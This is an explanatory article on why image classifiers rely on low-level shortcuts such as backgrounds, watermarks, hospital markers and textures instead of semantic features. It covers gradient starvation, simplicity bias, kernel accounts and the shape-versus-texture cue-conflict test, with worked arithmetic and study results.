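# Training Classifiers to Use Semantic Features Instead of Low-Level Shortcuts

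## Shortcuts and semantic features

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cow", "guitar" or "pneumonia". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers (weights). Developers collect labeled pictures, and an algorithm adjusts the weights until the network's answers match the labels, without anyone specifying what a cow looks like.

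The algorithm works by lowering a single number, the training loss. For each picture the network outputs a probability for every class, and the usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct one. A probability of 0.9 for the right answer costs about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 costs about 4.6. Standard training, also known as empirical risk minimisation, lowers the average cost over all n training examples:

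L(w) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ; w)

Here xᵢ is a picture, yᵢ its label and w the weights. The formula has no term for objects, so any pixel pattern that makes the right label more probable lowers the loss, whether it comes from the cow or from the field behind it.

A *cue* is a property of the input that could help predict the label, such as the cow's outline, the colour of its hide, or the grass. A *feature* is a pattern that the trained network computes from the input and can use in its decision. A picture may contain a dozen useful cues, but the network may compute features from only two of them.

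Developers usually test a trained network on a random part of the labelled pictures that they set aside before training. Because the split is random, the test pictures have the same statistics as the training pictures (they are "independent and identically distributed", or i.i.d.). A good score therefore shows that the network has done more than memorise, but not how well it will work on pictures from another camera, country or hospital. A difference between the training data and the data the classifier is later used on is a *distribution shift*, and a test that deliberately includes one is an out-of-distribution test.

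### What the labels leave open

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left, and moons in the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same layout. When the researchers moved the shapes elsewhere, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned position instead of shape.

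At least three rules fit the training pictures: classify by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. All three give the right labels on the training set and on an i.i.d. test set, so neither the loss nor the test score can distinguish them. *Shortcuts* (2020), written by three of the same researchers for The Gradient, concludes that there was no reason to expect the network to prefer shape. People prefer shape, but nothing in the data reflected that preference, and more data of the same sort would not have helped. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) restates the general result that two different causal accounts of the world can produce exactly the same training data and still differ on which feature will stay reliable.

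Moving the shapes exposes the position rule, but a network that counts white pixels would still pass that test. Detecting the pixel-counting rule requires changing the shapes' sizes. An out-of-distribution test reveals only the rules that its shift breaks.

Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts as "decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer" to harder conditions. Many later papers also apply the word to the cue that such a rule relies on. Here, a *shortcut* is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not under some conditions the classifier is meant to handle. Shortcut learning is the process by which a network comes to depend on such a cue.

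"Meant to handle" refers to somebody's intention, and I can't see a way to define the term without it. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) makes this dependence on intention explicit.

They call a correlation between the label and an input feature spurious if the feature is not relevant to solving the task as intended. A model takes a shortcut when it bases its decisions on such a correlation. Their example is a classifier that separates waterbirds from landbirds. If the task is to recognise the bird, the water behind it is spurious, but if the task were to recognise the habitat, the water would be relevant and the bird spurious. Some spurious correlations exist in the world, since waterbirds do spend more time near water. Others come from how people gathered the data, as when only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's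 signature. Better sampling can remove the correlation with the signature but not the one with the habitat.

A *semantic feature* is one tied to what makes an object a member of its class, such as its parts and their arrangement. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) describes semantic features as those "which make the object itself". Other papers use the term "core feature", though not always with the same meaning. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023), the core feature is the one that predicts the label better but is harder for the network to extract. We can't use that definition to choose between shape and position for the stars and moons, because both predict the label equally well.

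### Hospital markers on chest X-rays

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. They kept X-rays from a third system, in Indiana, for outside testing. Pneumonia labels appeared on 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images.

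The researchers scored each network by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). A network trained on images from both Mount Sinai and NIH reached 0.931 on new images from those two systems and 0.815 on the Indiana images. A rule that ignored the image and used only the hospital's pneumonia rate reached 0.861 on the joint Mount Sinai and NIH test set. The trained network scored 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone, so a good part of the 0.931 probably came from telling the hospitals apart.

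A separate network, trained only to name the hospital system, was right on 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images. One strong sign was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the field of view to mark the patient's left or right side. This finding concerns the separate network. Popular retellings, including the one in The Gradient, say that the pneumonia classifier looked only at these tokens, which the study doesn't show. Even the separate network did not need the token. On average, about 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital system with at least 95% certainty, so painting over the tokens would probably have left the shortcut in place.

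DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) provide more direct evidence in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. They trained classifiers for COVID-19, then swapped the left/right markers between positive and negative X-rays. The predicted odds of COVID-19 moved with the marker, and changed more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. They also found that some dubious cues, such as the patient's position in the image, were associated with COVID-19 in both of their datasets. A classifier can therefore do well on X-rays from a new hospital while still using a shortcut.

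*RoentMod* (2026), a study of synthetic changes to chest X-rays, lists site markers, patients' age and sex, and medical devices among the established causes of shortcut learning. Dartmouth Health researchers found that models could predict from knee X-rays, with surprising accuracy, whether a patient avoided beer or refried beans, although there is no medical basis for such a prediction.

### Textures, backgrounds and small marks

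The low-level cues that worry researchers fall roughly into three groups.

*Textures and colours* are local patterns that repeat across a surface. When Geirhos and colleagues gave standard networks an image of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant, the networks labelled it an elephant. Researchers call this tendency texture bias.

*Backgrounds and co-occurring objects* are cues outside the object itself. Networks that recognise cows on grass can fail on a cow on a beach, and one network labelled an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduced UrbanCars, a dataset for studying such cues under controlled conditions. The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In the training set, 95% of city cars have a city background and 95% have a city object beside them, such as a fire hydrant.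 Country cars appear with country backgrounds and country objects at the same rates.

*Small local marks* include the hospital tokens, photographers' signatures and watermarks. Li and colleagues found a watermark shortcut in ImageNet, a widely used collection of labelled photographs. Many training pictures of the class "carton" have Chinese writing across the middle, apparently the names of carton factories or their contacts, but none of the carton pictures in the validation set do. When the researchers laid a similar transparent watermark over every validation image, the overall accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard network, fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 percentage points. Changing the wording made little difference, so the network seems to rely on the presence of a watermark. An attacker can also plant a mark as a trigger that pushes the classifier towards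 a chosen class.

"Low-level" describes these shortcuts only loosely. It fits a colour tint or a watermark, but recognising a fire plug is hardly simpler than recognising a car. Some shortcuts are therefore not low-level, and some low-level features are not shortcuts.

A texture can be exactly what defines a class. Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, studied tasks such as classifying tissue samples, textiles and types of ground, where there is often no object outline to speak of. They split each image into frequency components: low frequencies carry slow changes in brightness across the picture, high frequencies carry fine detail. Networks based most of their decisions on a few low frequencies, which the researchers attribute to shading and camera effects, although the fine detail predicted the class better. Removing the lowest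 frequencies from both training and test images raised accuracy by up to 10% on ordinary test data and by up to 40% on images with artificial fog. Anyone who had set out to suppress texture in these tasks would have removed the semantic cue and kept the shortcut. (Their use of "shortcut" is somewhat wider than the one here, since it includes cues that hurt accuracy even without a distribution shift.)

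A recognisable object can also be a misleading cue. *SHORTKIT-ML* (2026) cites classifiers that use chest drains as a sign of a collapsed lung. Drains are the treatment, so the cue is absent in untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

A network that detects a real part of an object may still not recognize the object. Geirhos and colleagues describe an abstract pattern that networks label "guitar" with high certainty, perhaps because it contains something like strings or a curved body. A network that responds to such parts regardless of their arrangement will label images "guitar" when they contain no guitar. *Mask of Truth* (2025) warns, based on experiments with eye photographs, that a model may also focus on the correct region of an image without using the correct feature.

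### Taking the easy cue away

The usual remedy is *cue suppression*, which means weakening one cue while leaving the others as intact as possible. When position perfectly separates stars from moons, a network can drive its loss close to zero using position alone, so learning shape would barely reduce the loss further. If the training set is redrawn with every shape at a random position, a rule based on position is right only half the time. The best such a rule can do is give each class a probability of one half, which produces a loss of log 2, or about 0.69, per picture. The network can reduce its loss below that only by learning something other than position.

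Zech and colleagues in effect tested this idea. They drew training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital system, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two. With pneumonia rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the network scored 0.899 on images from those two systems and 0.641 on the Indiana images. With 5% at each, the hospital no longer predicted the disease. The score on the two training systems fell to 0.739, and the Indiana score rose to 0.732. The Indiana set had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its scores are imprecise, but the change is in the expected direction.

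Alavi calculates how much each cue influences a simple linear classifier trained on unlimited data. If each cue agrees with the label in a fixed share ρ of the training examples, independently of the other cues, its influence on the decision is log(ρ/(1−ρ)). A background that agrees with the label 95% of the time has an influence of 2.94, and one that agrees 50% of the time has an influence of 0. The classifier is right when the cues that point to the correct class have more total influence than those that point away from it.

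For suppression to produce a semantic classifier, two things have to hold.

One condition is that the training images still contain an intact semantic cue that matches the label. Edits can damage the cue or make the label wrong. Alavi pasted photographed birds onto land and water scenes, added a watermark as another shortcut, and randomised the backgrounds. When the edits changed only the background, accuracy on the worst combination of shortcuts was 93.4%. It fell to 63.4% when 5% of the edits also swapped in a bird of the other class but kept the old label. The remaining semantic cue also limits how accurate the classifier can be. In a cat-versus-dog task with four artificial shortcuts, randomising all four raised worst-case accuracy from 0% to 70.9%, close to the roughly 73% achievable from the animals alone in those small images.

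The other condition is that the network doesn't switch to a remaining shortcut. Randomising position in the star-and-moon pictures leaves the white-pixel count unchanged, so a network could use that instead of shape. Li and colleagues saw the same pattern in UrbanCars and named it the Whac-A-Mole problem. A training method that used labels for the background, but not for the object beside the car, reduced the accuracy lost on unusual backgrounds from 14.6 to 4.2 percentage points but increased the accuracy lost on unusual objects from 11.3 to 26.9 points.

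Alavi's arithmetic shows that this can happen even when the network's use of the second shortcut does not grow. Suppose the semantic cue agrees with the label 90% of the time (influence 2.20), the background 95% (2.94) and the neighbouring object 93% (2.59). If only the object is misleading in a picture, the total is 2.20 + 2.94 − 2.59 = 2.55, and the classifier is right. Randomising the background in training reduces its influence to zero, so it no longer offsets the object's influence. The total becomes 2.20 − 2.59 = −0.39, and the classifier is wrong.

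In the same model, the result for the picture in which both shortcuts mislead improves from −3.33 to −0.39, but the classifier still gets it wrong. Suppressing another shortcut never makes the worst case worse. Not every shortcut has to be found, because the classifier is right on all combinations once the semantic cue's influence exceeds the combined influence of the remaining shortcuts.

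## Why training favours the easy cue

In Alavi's linear model, a cue's influence depends only on how often it agrees with the label. Neural networks often don't follow this rule. They can rely on one cue more than its accuracy justifies and ignore another that always agrees with the label. This is partly because a cue that the network learns early leaves less for it to learn from the others.

### Gradient starvation

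Take a task with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. The network computes a score f(x) for each picture and chooses +1 if the score is positive. For two classes, cross-entropy becomes the logistic loss:

loss = log(1 + e^(−m)), where m = y · f(x)

The quantity m is the *margin*. It is positive when the network is right and grows with the network's confidence. Training works by gradient descent: the algorithm calculates how the loss would change with each weight, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The push from each example is proportional to

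1 / (1 + e^m)

which is the probability that the network still gives to the wrong class. At the start the margin is near 0 and this gradient weight is 0.5. At a margin of 4 it is about 0.018, or 28 times smaller.

A margin has the same effect whichever cue produced it. If the water in the background has already brought a picture of a duck to a margin of 4, that picture does very little to train the weights that could detect the bill. This suggests that a cue's reliability early in training matters a good deal.

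Suppose a linear classifier starts with all its weights at zero. Every training example has an easy cue of size 3 and a harder cue of size 1, and both point to the right class. Each training step changes the two weights in the ratio 3 to 1. The score multiplies each weight by its cue, so the cues contribute to the margin in the ratio 9 to 1. When the margin reaches 4, the easy cue contributes 3.6 and the harder cue 0.4. On a picture where the easy cue points to the wrong class, the margin is 0.4 − 3.6 = −3.2, and the classifier is 96% confident in the wrong class.

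Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, named this effect *gradient starvation* and proved a version of it for a network with one hidden layer (a layer of units between input and output). In their theorem the easy cue is the more frequent one. Every example of a class contains pattern A, a fraction λ also contains pattern B, and neither pattern occurs in the other class. Training stops once the network is at least 1 − δ confident on every example of the class. Its confidence on an input that contains only B is then at most

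1 / (1 + e^(−λ log((1−δ)/δ)))

With λ = 0.1 and δ = 0.0001, the bound is 72%, even though B perfectly predicts the class and the network is at least 99.99% confident on every training example.

They also trained a standard network on photographs of cats and dogs after brightening all the dogs and darkening all the cats. It correctly classified 100% of new photographs with the same change in brightness, but only 43.2% of unaltered ones, which is worse than guessing. The training photographs still showed the animals' ears, whiskers and body shapes.

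Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, gave the idea a general definition. They split the patterns available to a network into separate features, each with a strength s, and write z* for the trained network's response to a feature. Feature i starves feature j if

dz*ⱼ / d(sᵢ²) < 0

In words, making i stronger lowers the network's final response to j. They derived this inequality for two overlapping features of unequal strength.

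A small change in the data can make a network rely on the easy cue alone. In one experiment, the two classes formed curved bands of points in a plane, and the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the researchers shifted the points just enough for a straight line to separate the bands, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Neither longer training nor the usual methods against overfitting made it use the vertical one as well.

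If starvation is the cause, keeping the scores small should help the network learn the harder cue, because the gradient weights then stay well above zero. Pezeshki and colleagues tested this by adding a penalty on the squared score, a method they call spectral decoupling. One task was to tell blond from dark hair in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which blond men make up 0.85% of the training pictures. Accuracy on the worst-performing combination of hair colour and gender rose from 40.4% to 83.2%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%.

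Their results on Colored MNIST are harder to interpret. This dataset consists of handwritten digits in red or green, and the task is to tell 0–4 from 5–9. Colour agreed with the label on 90% of one part of the training set and 80% of the other, but on only 10% of the test images. Standard training scored 23.7% on the test and spectral decoupling 68.4%. However, a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so the digit's shape agrees with the label only 75% of the time. Colour was the better predictor during training, so even an ideal statistical rule would have followed it. Standard training could therefore have scored this low without starvation.

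Starvation can also be useful when the dominant cue still holds in the test data, because a network that never learns the weaker cues has fewer accidental patterns to overfit.

### Predictivity and availability

The Colored MNIST problem arises because a cue can dominate by being either more reliable or easier to use. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mozer and colleagues built artificial data that let them vary these two properties independently. *Predictivity* is how reliably a cue indicates the label in the training data. *Availability* is how easily a network can extract the cue from the input, whatever its predictivity. The "strength" in the definition of starvation mixes predictivity and availability.

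Each example in their data starts as two numbers, a core feature z_c and a shortcut feature z_s. Within class y, both follow bell curves with variance 1, centred on yμ_c and yμ_s, and the two numbers are correlated. The predictivity ρ of a feature is the share of examples in which its sign matches the label:

ρ = Φ(μ)

where Φ(μ) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below μ. Let the core feature have a predictivity of 0.9, the shortcut 0.85, and the correlation be 0.6. The class means are then about 1.28 for the core feature and 1.04 for the shortcut. The best linear rule weights them in proportion to

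core: μ_c − 0.6 μ_s = 1.28 − 0.62 = 0.66

shortcut: μ_s − 0.6 μ_c = 1.04 − 0.77 = 0.27

The subtractions stop the rule from counting shared information twice. The core feature gets about 2.5 times the weight of the shortcut. The rule is right 90.7% of the time, against 90% for the core feature alone and 85% for the shortcut alone, so adding the shortcut to the core feature raises accuracy by less than one percentage point.

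The researchers then placed the two numbers in a 100-dimensional input, each along its own random direction, and multiplied each by an amplification factor. Amplifying the shortcut makes it more available without changing its predictivity. It doesn't change the best rule either, since a classifier can cancel the amplification with a smaller weight.

They measure how much a classifier relies on the shortcut at 900 test points spread evenly over the values of the two features. The score is +1 for a classifier that follows only the shortcut, −1 for one that follows only the core feature, and 0 for one that uses both equally. The best rule in the worked example scores about −0.67. A network's *shortcut bias* is its score minus the best rule's. One trained network they plot had a bias of 0.53.

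When the two features were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the more available one. With enough amplification, they relied mainly on the shortcut even when it was less predictive. Hermann and colleagues then varied the network. With the shortcut at a predictivity of 0.85 and amplified 64 times as much as the core feature, deeper networks had a larger bias. Purely linear networks had little, but one hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it. (Most networks use ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one through unchanged.)

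These networks were trained with squared error, so the bias is not limited to cross-entropy. With squared error, the gradient with respect to an example's score is proportional to the gap between the score and the target, so it also shrinks once an easy cue has closed most of that gap.

In images, a feature can be more available simply because it is larger. The researchers trained ResNet-18, a small standard image network, on images of a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features. The larger they made the circle, the more the network relied on it. When the circle had four times the area of the square, the network relied more on the circle than on the square, even when the circle was less predictive. The background usually covers more of a photograph than the object does, which may be one reason networks so often rely on the background.

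Their tests with photographs support this. They used Waterbirds, a dataset of photographed birds pasted onto land and water scenes, and kept the bird's predictivity at 0.99. As the background became more predictive, the networks' accuracy on birds in the "wrong" scene fell much faster than it would have under the best statistical rule. Enlarging the birds, removing patches of background and taking the colour out of the background each raised that accuracy. Nobody has a formula for the availability of a real background, so here the researchers infer it from the network's behaviour.

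### Perfect cues that networks ignore

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly et al., 2020) studies a more extreme case. *Simplicity bias* is the tendency of training to find simple rules. The paper defines a cue as simpler if a boundary that uses it needs fewer straight pieces. A linear coordinate needs only one piece, because one class lies above zero and the other below. On a banded coordinate the classes alternate, so five bands need four pieces.

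The main dataset had one linear coordinate and 49 coordinates with five bands each. Each of the 50 predicted the label perfectly on its own. After training, shuffling the linear coordinate's values among the test examples left the networks no better than guessing. Shuffling the other 49 at once did not noticeably change their predictions or confidence. The same networks could learn the banded coordinates, reaching 100% accuracy once the linear one was removed.

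The result also held for images. One class of images showed a handwritten 0 above a small photograph of a car, and the other showed a handwritten 1 above a photograph of a truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit, although one of them, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

Simplicity bias could reduce accuracy even without a distribution shift, because networks could rely on a simple cue that was less reliable than the complex ones. In another dataset, the linear coordinate was right 95% of the time and the banded ones, now with seven bands, were always right. The networks scored 94% to 95% on new data, although the banded coordinates would have allowed 100%. Their accuracy on the training data was between 98% and nearly 100%, so they had probably memorised many of the examples on which the simple cue failed.

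Shah and colleagues also proved a version for a network with one hidden layer, using data with one linear coordinate, one coordinate with three bands and many coordinates of pure noise. After a few training steps, the weights on the linear coordinate exceed those on the banded one by a factor that grows roughly with the square root of the number of coordinates. Şirin and colleagues trace this difference to one step of the proof. For the linear coordinate, label times value is always 1, so every example pushes the weight in the same direction. For the banded coordinate, the product is 1, −1 or 0, so the pushes largely cancel. This mechanism differs from starvation because it slows learning of the harder cue from the first step, before the easy cue has raised any margins.

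*Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) extended the theorem to a much wider family of data. The coordinates can have almost any distributions, provided they are independent within each class and only one of them separates the classes with a single cut. Under some technical conditions, an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer learns to use only that coordinate. In the paper's experiments, networks trained on Waterbirds and on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, depended on only a few directions in the input, while a separate network trained on everything else still reached high accuracy.

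A network can still learn a harder cue when the easy one does not fully determine the answer. In *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, Du (2023) trained a network to name the object in photographs that were each paired with a digit. Cars and cats came with the digit 1, and trucks and dogs with another digit. The network learned to use the digit to narrow the answer to two classes, then the photograph to choose between them. When Du showed it dogs with the digit 1, it called 99% of them cats. Across all combinations of digit and photograph, its accuracy was only 49.2%, but it told vehicles from animals 96.8% of the time.

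Gradient starvation would produce this pattern. The digit 1 leaves car and cat equally likely, so the gradient weight stays near 0.5 until the network learns to tell them apart from the photograph. The digit already separates cats from dogs, so little gradient remains for learning that difference from the photographs. The network still encodes some of it, which later repair can use. Du used artificial pairings, and such a clean hierarchy may be hard to find in ordinary photographs.

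### When more data helps

More examples can change which cue wins. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as the task of writing down all the training labels in as few bits as possible. One way is to describe a classifier first and then add, for each label, whatever information the classifier fails to supply. For a classifier p and N examples, the total length is

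L(p) + N · D(p)

plus a part that is the same for every classifier. L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the classifier, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per label because its predictions are imperfect. The account predicts that a network will learn the classifier with the smallest total.

As an invented example, suppose a background rule takes 100 bits to describe and needs 0.6 extra bits per label, while a shape rule takes 1,000 bits and needs 0.2. The background rule gives the shorter total description up to 2,250 examples, where both total 1,450 bits, and the shape rule gives the shorter one after that. A third rule also uses many small marks, each specific to one hospital or camera. It takes 10,000 bits and needs 0.1 extra bits per label, so it gives the shortest description beyond 90,000 examples. As the number of examples grows, the shortest description therefore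 switches from a simple shortcut to the semantic cue, and then to a complicated shortcut.

The account also fits Geirhos and colleagues' experiment with stars and moons. Position and shape both predict those labels perfectly, so neither rule needs extra length to correct labels, and the simpler rule stays shorter however many examples there are. When the simple cue is right only 95% of the time, its errors add length, so the rule using the banded coordinates should eventually become shorter overall. However, Shah and colleagues already had enough examples for their networks to learn the bands when those were the only cue.

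Marty and colleagues tested the predictions on handwritten digits that carried a colour and a watermark along one edge. They estimated the description length of each rule by training a network on that cue alone and measuring the excess loss it accumulated on new examples before it settled. More excess loss meant a longer description. They then trained networks on sets of increasing size and recorded when the main cue changed. Across their settings, the predicted and observed switch points correlated at 0.976. When the watermarks were informative, networks relied most on the digit's shape at intermediate training-set sizes, then relied on it less as they learned the watermarks. Adding more watermark patterns delayed that switch.

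This is good evidence that the trade-off exists, at least on small artificial images. But the predictions start from measured learning speeds, so they don't explain why one cue is quicker to learn than another. The real networks also moved gradually from cue to cue, while the theory predicts a sudden switch.

### The kernel account

One explanation of learning speed uses the *neural tangent kernel*, which measures how much a small training step on one picture changes the network's score for another. The kernel is large when the same weights affect both scores in the same way. In a very wide network, the kernel hardly changes during training, so researchers can calculate the course of training in advance.

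The calculation divides the scores for the whole training set into patterns, such as "high for pictures with water, low for pictures with land". Some patterns, the *eigenfunctions* of the kernel, have a special property: training changes their size but not their form. Each has an eigenvalue λ, which sets its speed. With squared error, the part of the error along an eigenfunction shrinks in proportion to

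e^(−ηλt)

where η is the step size and t the training time. Compare two eigenfunctions with eigenvalues of 10 and 1. When the error along the faster one has fallen to 1% of its starting value, 63% of the error along the slower one remains.

In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) connect shortcuts with the largest eigenvalues. For a linear network on clustered data, they prove that directions pointing towards larger clusters have larger eigenvalues, provided the cluster centres are about equally far from the origin. The network therefore learns those directions sooner. In the bird images, the clusters of waterbirds in front of water and landbirds in front of land hold most of the examples.

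The advantage persists after training. If the cluster centres lie at right angles to each other, the final weight on a cluster's direction has size

πr / (V + πr²)

where π is the cluster's share of the data, r the distance of its centre from the origin, and V the average variance within clusters. Take r = 1, a common cluster with 47.5% of the data and a rare one with 2.5%. If the clusters are tight (V = 0.01), the weights are 0.98 and 0.71. If they are spread out (V = 0.5), the weights are 0.49 and 0.05, so the common cluster now counts about ten times as much. Real image classes vary a lot, which makes the second case the more relevant one.

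Lim and colleagues prove that, as spectral decoupling's penalty on the scores grows, a linear network's decision boundary approaches the one it would learn with squared error. That boundary still depends on cluster size, so holding down the margins removes one cause of the imbalance but leaves another, the uneven data.

Hermann and colleagues measured shortcut bias, which is reliance on a shortcut beyond what the training statistics justify, and found almost none in linear networks. The linear network here relies on the shortcut only about as much as those statistics justify, though that can still be too much once the statistics change.

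Hermann and colleagues also use the kernel to explain this extra reliance. They prove that amplifying a feature does not make a linear network favour it. For ReLU networks, they find that the network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product of amplification and class mean. Taken at face value, this means that the network in the worked example favours the shortcut once the shortcut's amplification exceeds the core feature's by a factor of 1.28/1.04, or about 1.24. The result depends on an approximation to the kernel and on very small variation within classes. It also gives only the direction of the preference, not how biased a particular network will be.

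The theorems cover the following cases:

| Source | Network | Data | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tachet des Combes and colleagues | One hidden layer, with restricted starting weights | Linearly separable classes, with patterns of unequal frequency | Cross-entropy |
| Pezeshki and colleagues | Very wide, with a fixed kernel | Two weakly overlapping features | Cross-entropy with a penalty on large weights |
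| Shah and colleagues | One hidden layer, with fixed output weights | One linear and one three-band coordinate, plus noise | Hinge loss, which is zero once the margin reaches 1 |
| Morwani and colleagues | One hidden layer, infinitely wide | Independent coordinates, one of them linearly separable | Cross-entropy |
| Hermann and colleagues | One hidden layer, very wide | Two features with little variation within classes | Squared error |
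| Lim and colleagues | Linear | Bell-shaped clusters of unequal size | Squared error |

None of them covers a deep network trained on photographs, so the evidence there comes from measurements. Lim and colleagues took a ResNet-18 that already had some training and measured how closely different labellings of the pictures matched the top eigenfunctions of its kernel. On both Waterbirds and CelebA, the shortcut labelling matched them better than the true labels did. This match is informative, whereas the shortcut labelling's agreement with the network's predictions is expected, because the researchers chose that labelling by inspecting those predictions.

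### Low-frequency shortcuts

In the texture tasks of Şirin and colleagues, networks relied more on low frequencies than on fine detail, even though the fine detail was more predictive. This is a practical counterpart to the simple cue that was right only 95% of the time. To find out which frequencies a network used, they removed one narrow band at a time from the test images and measured the loss in accuracy.

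Low frequencies hold most of the energy in an image. In Hermann and colleagues' terms, this probably gives them a large amplification and so makes them highly available. A well-known theoretical result that networks learn low-frequency functions first supports this explanation only indirectly, because frequency in that result means how quickly the output varies as the input changes, not how quickly brightness varies across a picture.

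The shortcut depends on the task. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs of objects, removing low frequencies raised accuracy by only 0.6%, and the networks already used a wider range of frequencies. On satellite images and pictures of galaxies, the same edit lowered accuracy by about 1% on ordinary test images and raised it by 3% to 7% on corrupted ones. Low frequencies carry information about those classes, but a network that depends on them is less robust to image corruption.

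Shrinking images to save computing time can also strengthen the shortcut. When a network classified types of ground, the lowest frequency band accounted for 28% of its accuracy at 224 × 224 pixels and 47% at 56 × 56.

Pretraining on large image collections helps in some cases. On the ground images, Şirin and colleagues found that removing low frequencies still improved DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model, by 1.5% on ordinary test images and 4% on corrupted ones. The much larger DINOv3 gained nothing on ordinary images, which suggests that it had largely avoided the shortcut. In tissue classification, a ResNet-50 trained from scratch improved from 84% to 88% after the same edit. Hibou-L, which is more than ten times larger and was pretrained on tissue images, reached 90%.

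## How reliance on a cue is measured

One way to measure how much a network relies on a cue is to remove the cue from the test images, as Şirin and colleagues did with frequency bands. Another is to build a *cue conflict*, a test input in which two cues indicate different classes, and record which cue's class the network predicts. For shape and texture, the two methods have produced nearly opposite results on the same network.

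### The cue-conflict test

The cat with elephant skin is one of the conflict images that Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues made for *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018). CNNs, or convolutional neural networks, apply the same small filters at every position in an image. The researchers started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 classes such as cat, clock and bottle, and 48 pictures of textures, three per class. An animal's texture was usually a patch of its skin or fur. For a manufactured object such as a bottle, they used a picture of many copies side by side. They kept only pictures that all four networks in the study classified correctly.

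They merged a photograph and a texture by style transfer, which adjusts the pixels of an image until a trained network responds to it in two prescribed ways. Write F_ip for the response of the network's i-th pattern detector at position p. In some layers, the responses have to match those to the cat photograph, which fixes where things are. The sums

G_ij = Σₚ F_ip F_jp

have to match those for the elephant skin. G_ij measures how strongly patterns i and j occur together. It adds up all positions, so it keeps no record of where they occur.

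Geirhos and colleagues made 1,280 images, five for each of the 256 pairings of a shape class with a texture class. They excluded from the analysis the 80 images whose shape and texture classes were the same. Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then clicked on one of 16 class icons. The instructions favoured neither shape nor texture. The researchers mapped the networks' 1,000 ImageNet classes onto the same 16 classes.

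If a classifier labels S images by their shape and T by their texture, its shape bias is

shape bias = S / (S + T)

Shape bias excludes answers that match neither cue. It therefore differs from *conflict accuracy*, which is the share of all conflict images that a classifier labels by the intended cue.

People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. People who were told to ignore shape and click on the texture still chose the shape much of the time. The researchers attributed the networks' lower shape bias to the training data rather than the design of the networks, because training on Stylized-ImageNet, which gives each picture the style of a random painting, raised ResNet-50's shape bias to 81%.

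The researchers also tested networks on images without texture, using silhouettes and edge drawings. The networks did much worse than people on both. But a network trained on photographs may fail on edge drawings just because its training included none. The researchers gave the conflict test more weight because its stylised images look more like photographs.

### Objections to the test

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) first object that the texture pictures contain shape. A picture of many bottles contains bottle outlines, and some of them survive style transfer, so a network that answers "bottle" may be recognising the shape of a small bottle. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found statistical signs of the same problem. Classes that networks recognised well from the stylised texture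 tended to be ones they also recognised well from pure shape.

Style transfer also spreads the texture over the whole image, while the shape occupies only the middle. A CNN that adds up evidence across positions therefore gets more evidence for the texture class. A control experiment in the 2018 study supports this objection. When Geirhos and colleagues cut textures to the outline of an object and left the background white, the networks' texture bias was weaker. The researchers considered these images harder to interpret because filled outlines don't separate texture and shape as cleanly.

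The icons on the response screen were silhouettes, which may have biased people towards choosing by shape. Burgert and colleagues used written class names in their own experiment but did not rerun the conflict test with them, so nobody knows how much the icons mattered.

Kim and colleagues also object to the formula. A network that recognises the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% has a shape bias of 80%. A network that recognises the shape in 80% and the texture in 20% has the same shape bias, although it is ten times as good at recognising both. A rising shape bias can therefore mean that a network has become better at recognising shape, or only that it has become worse at recognising texture.

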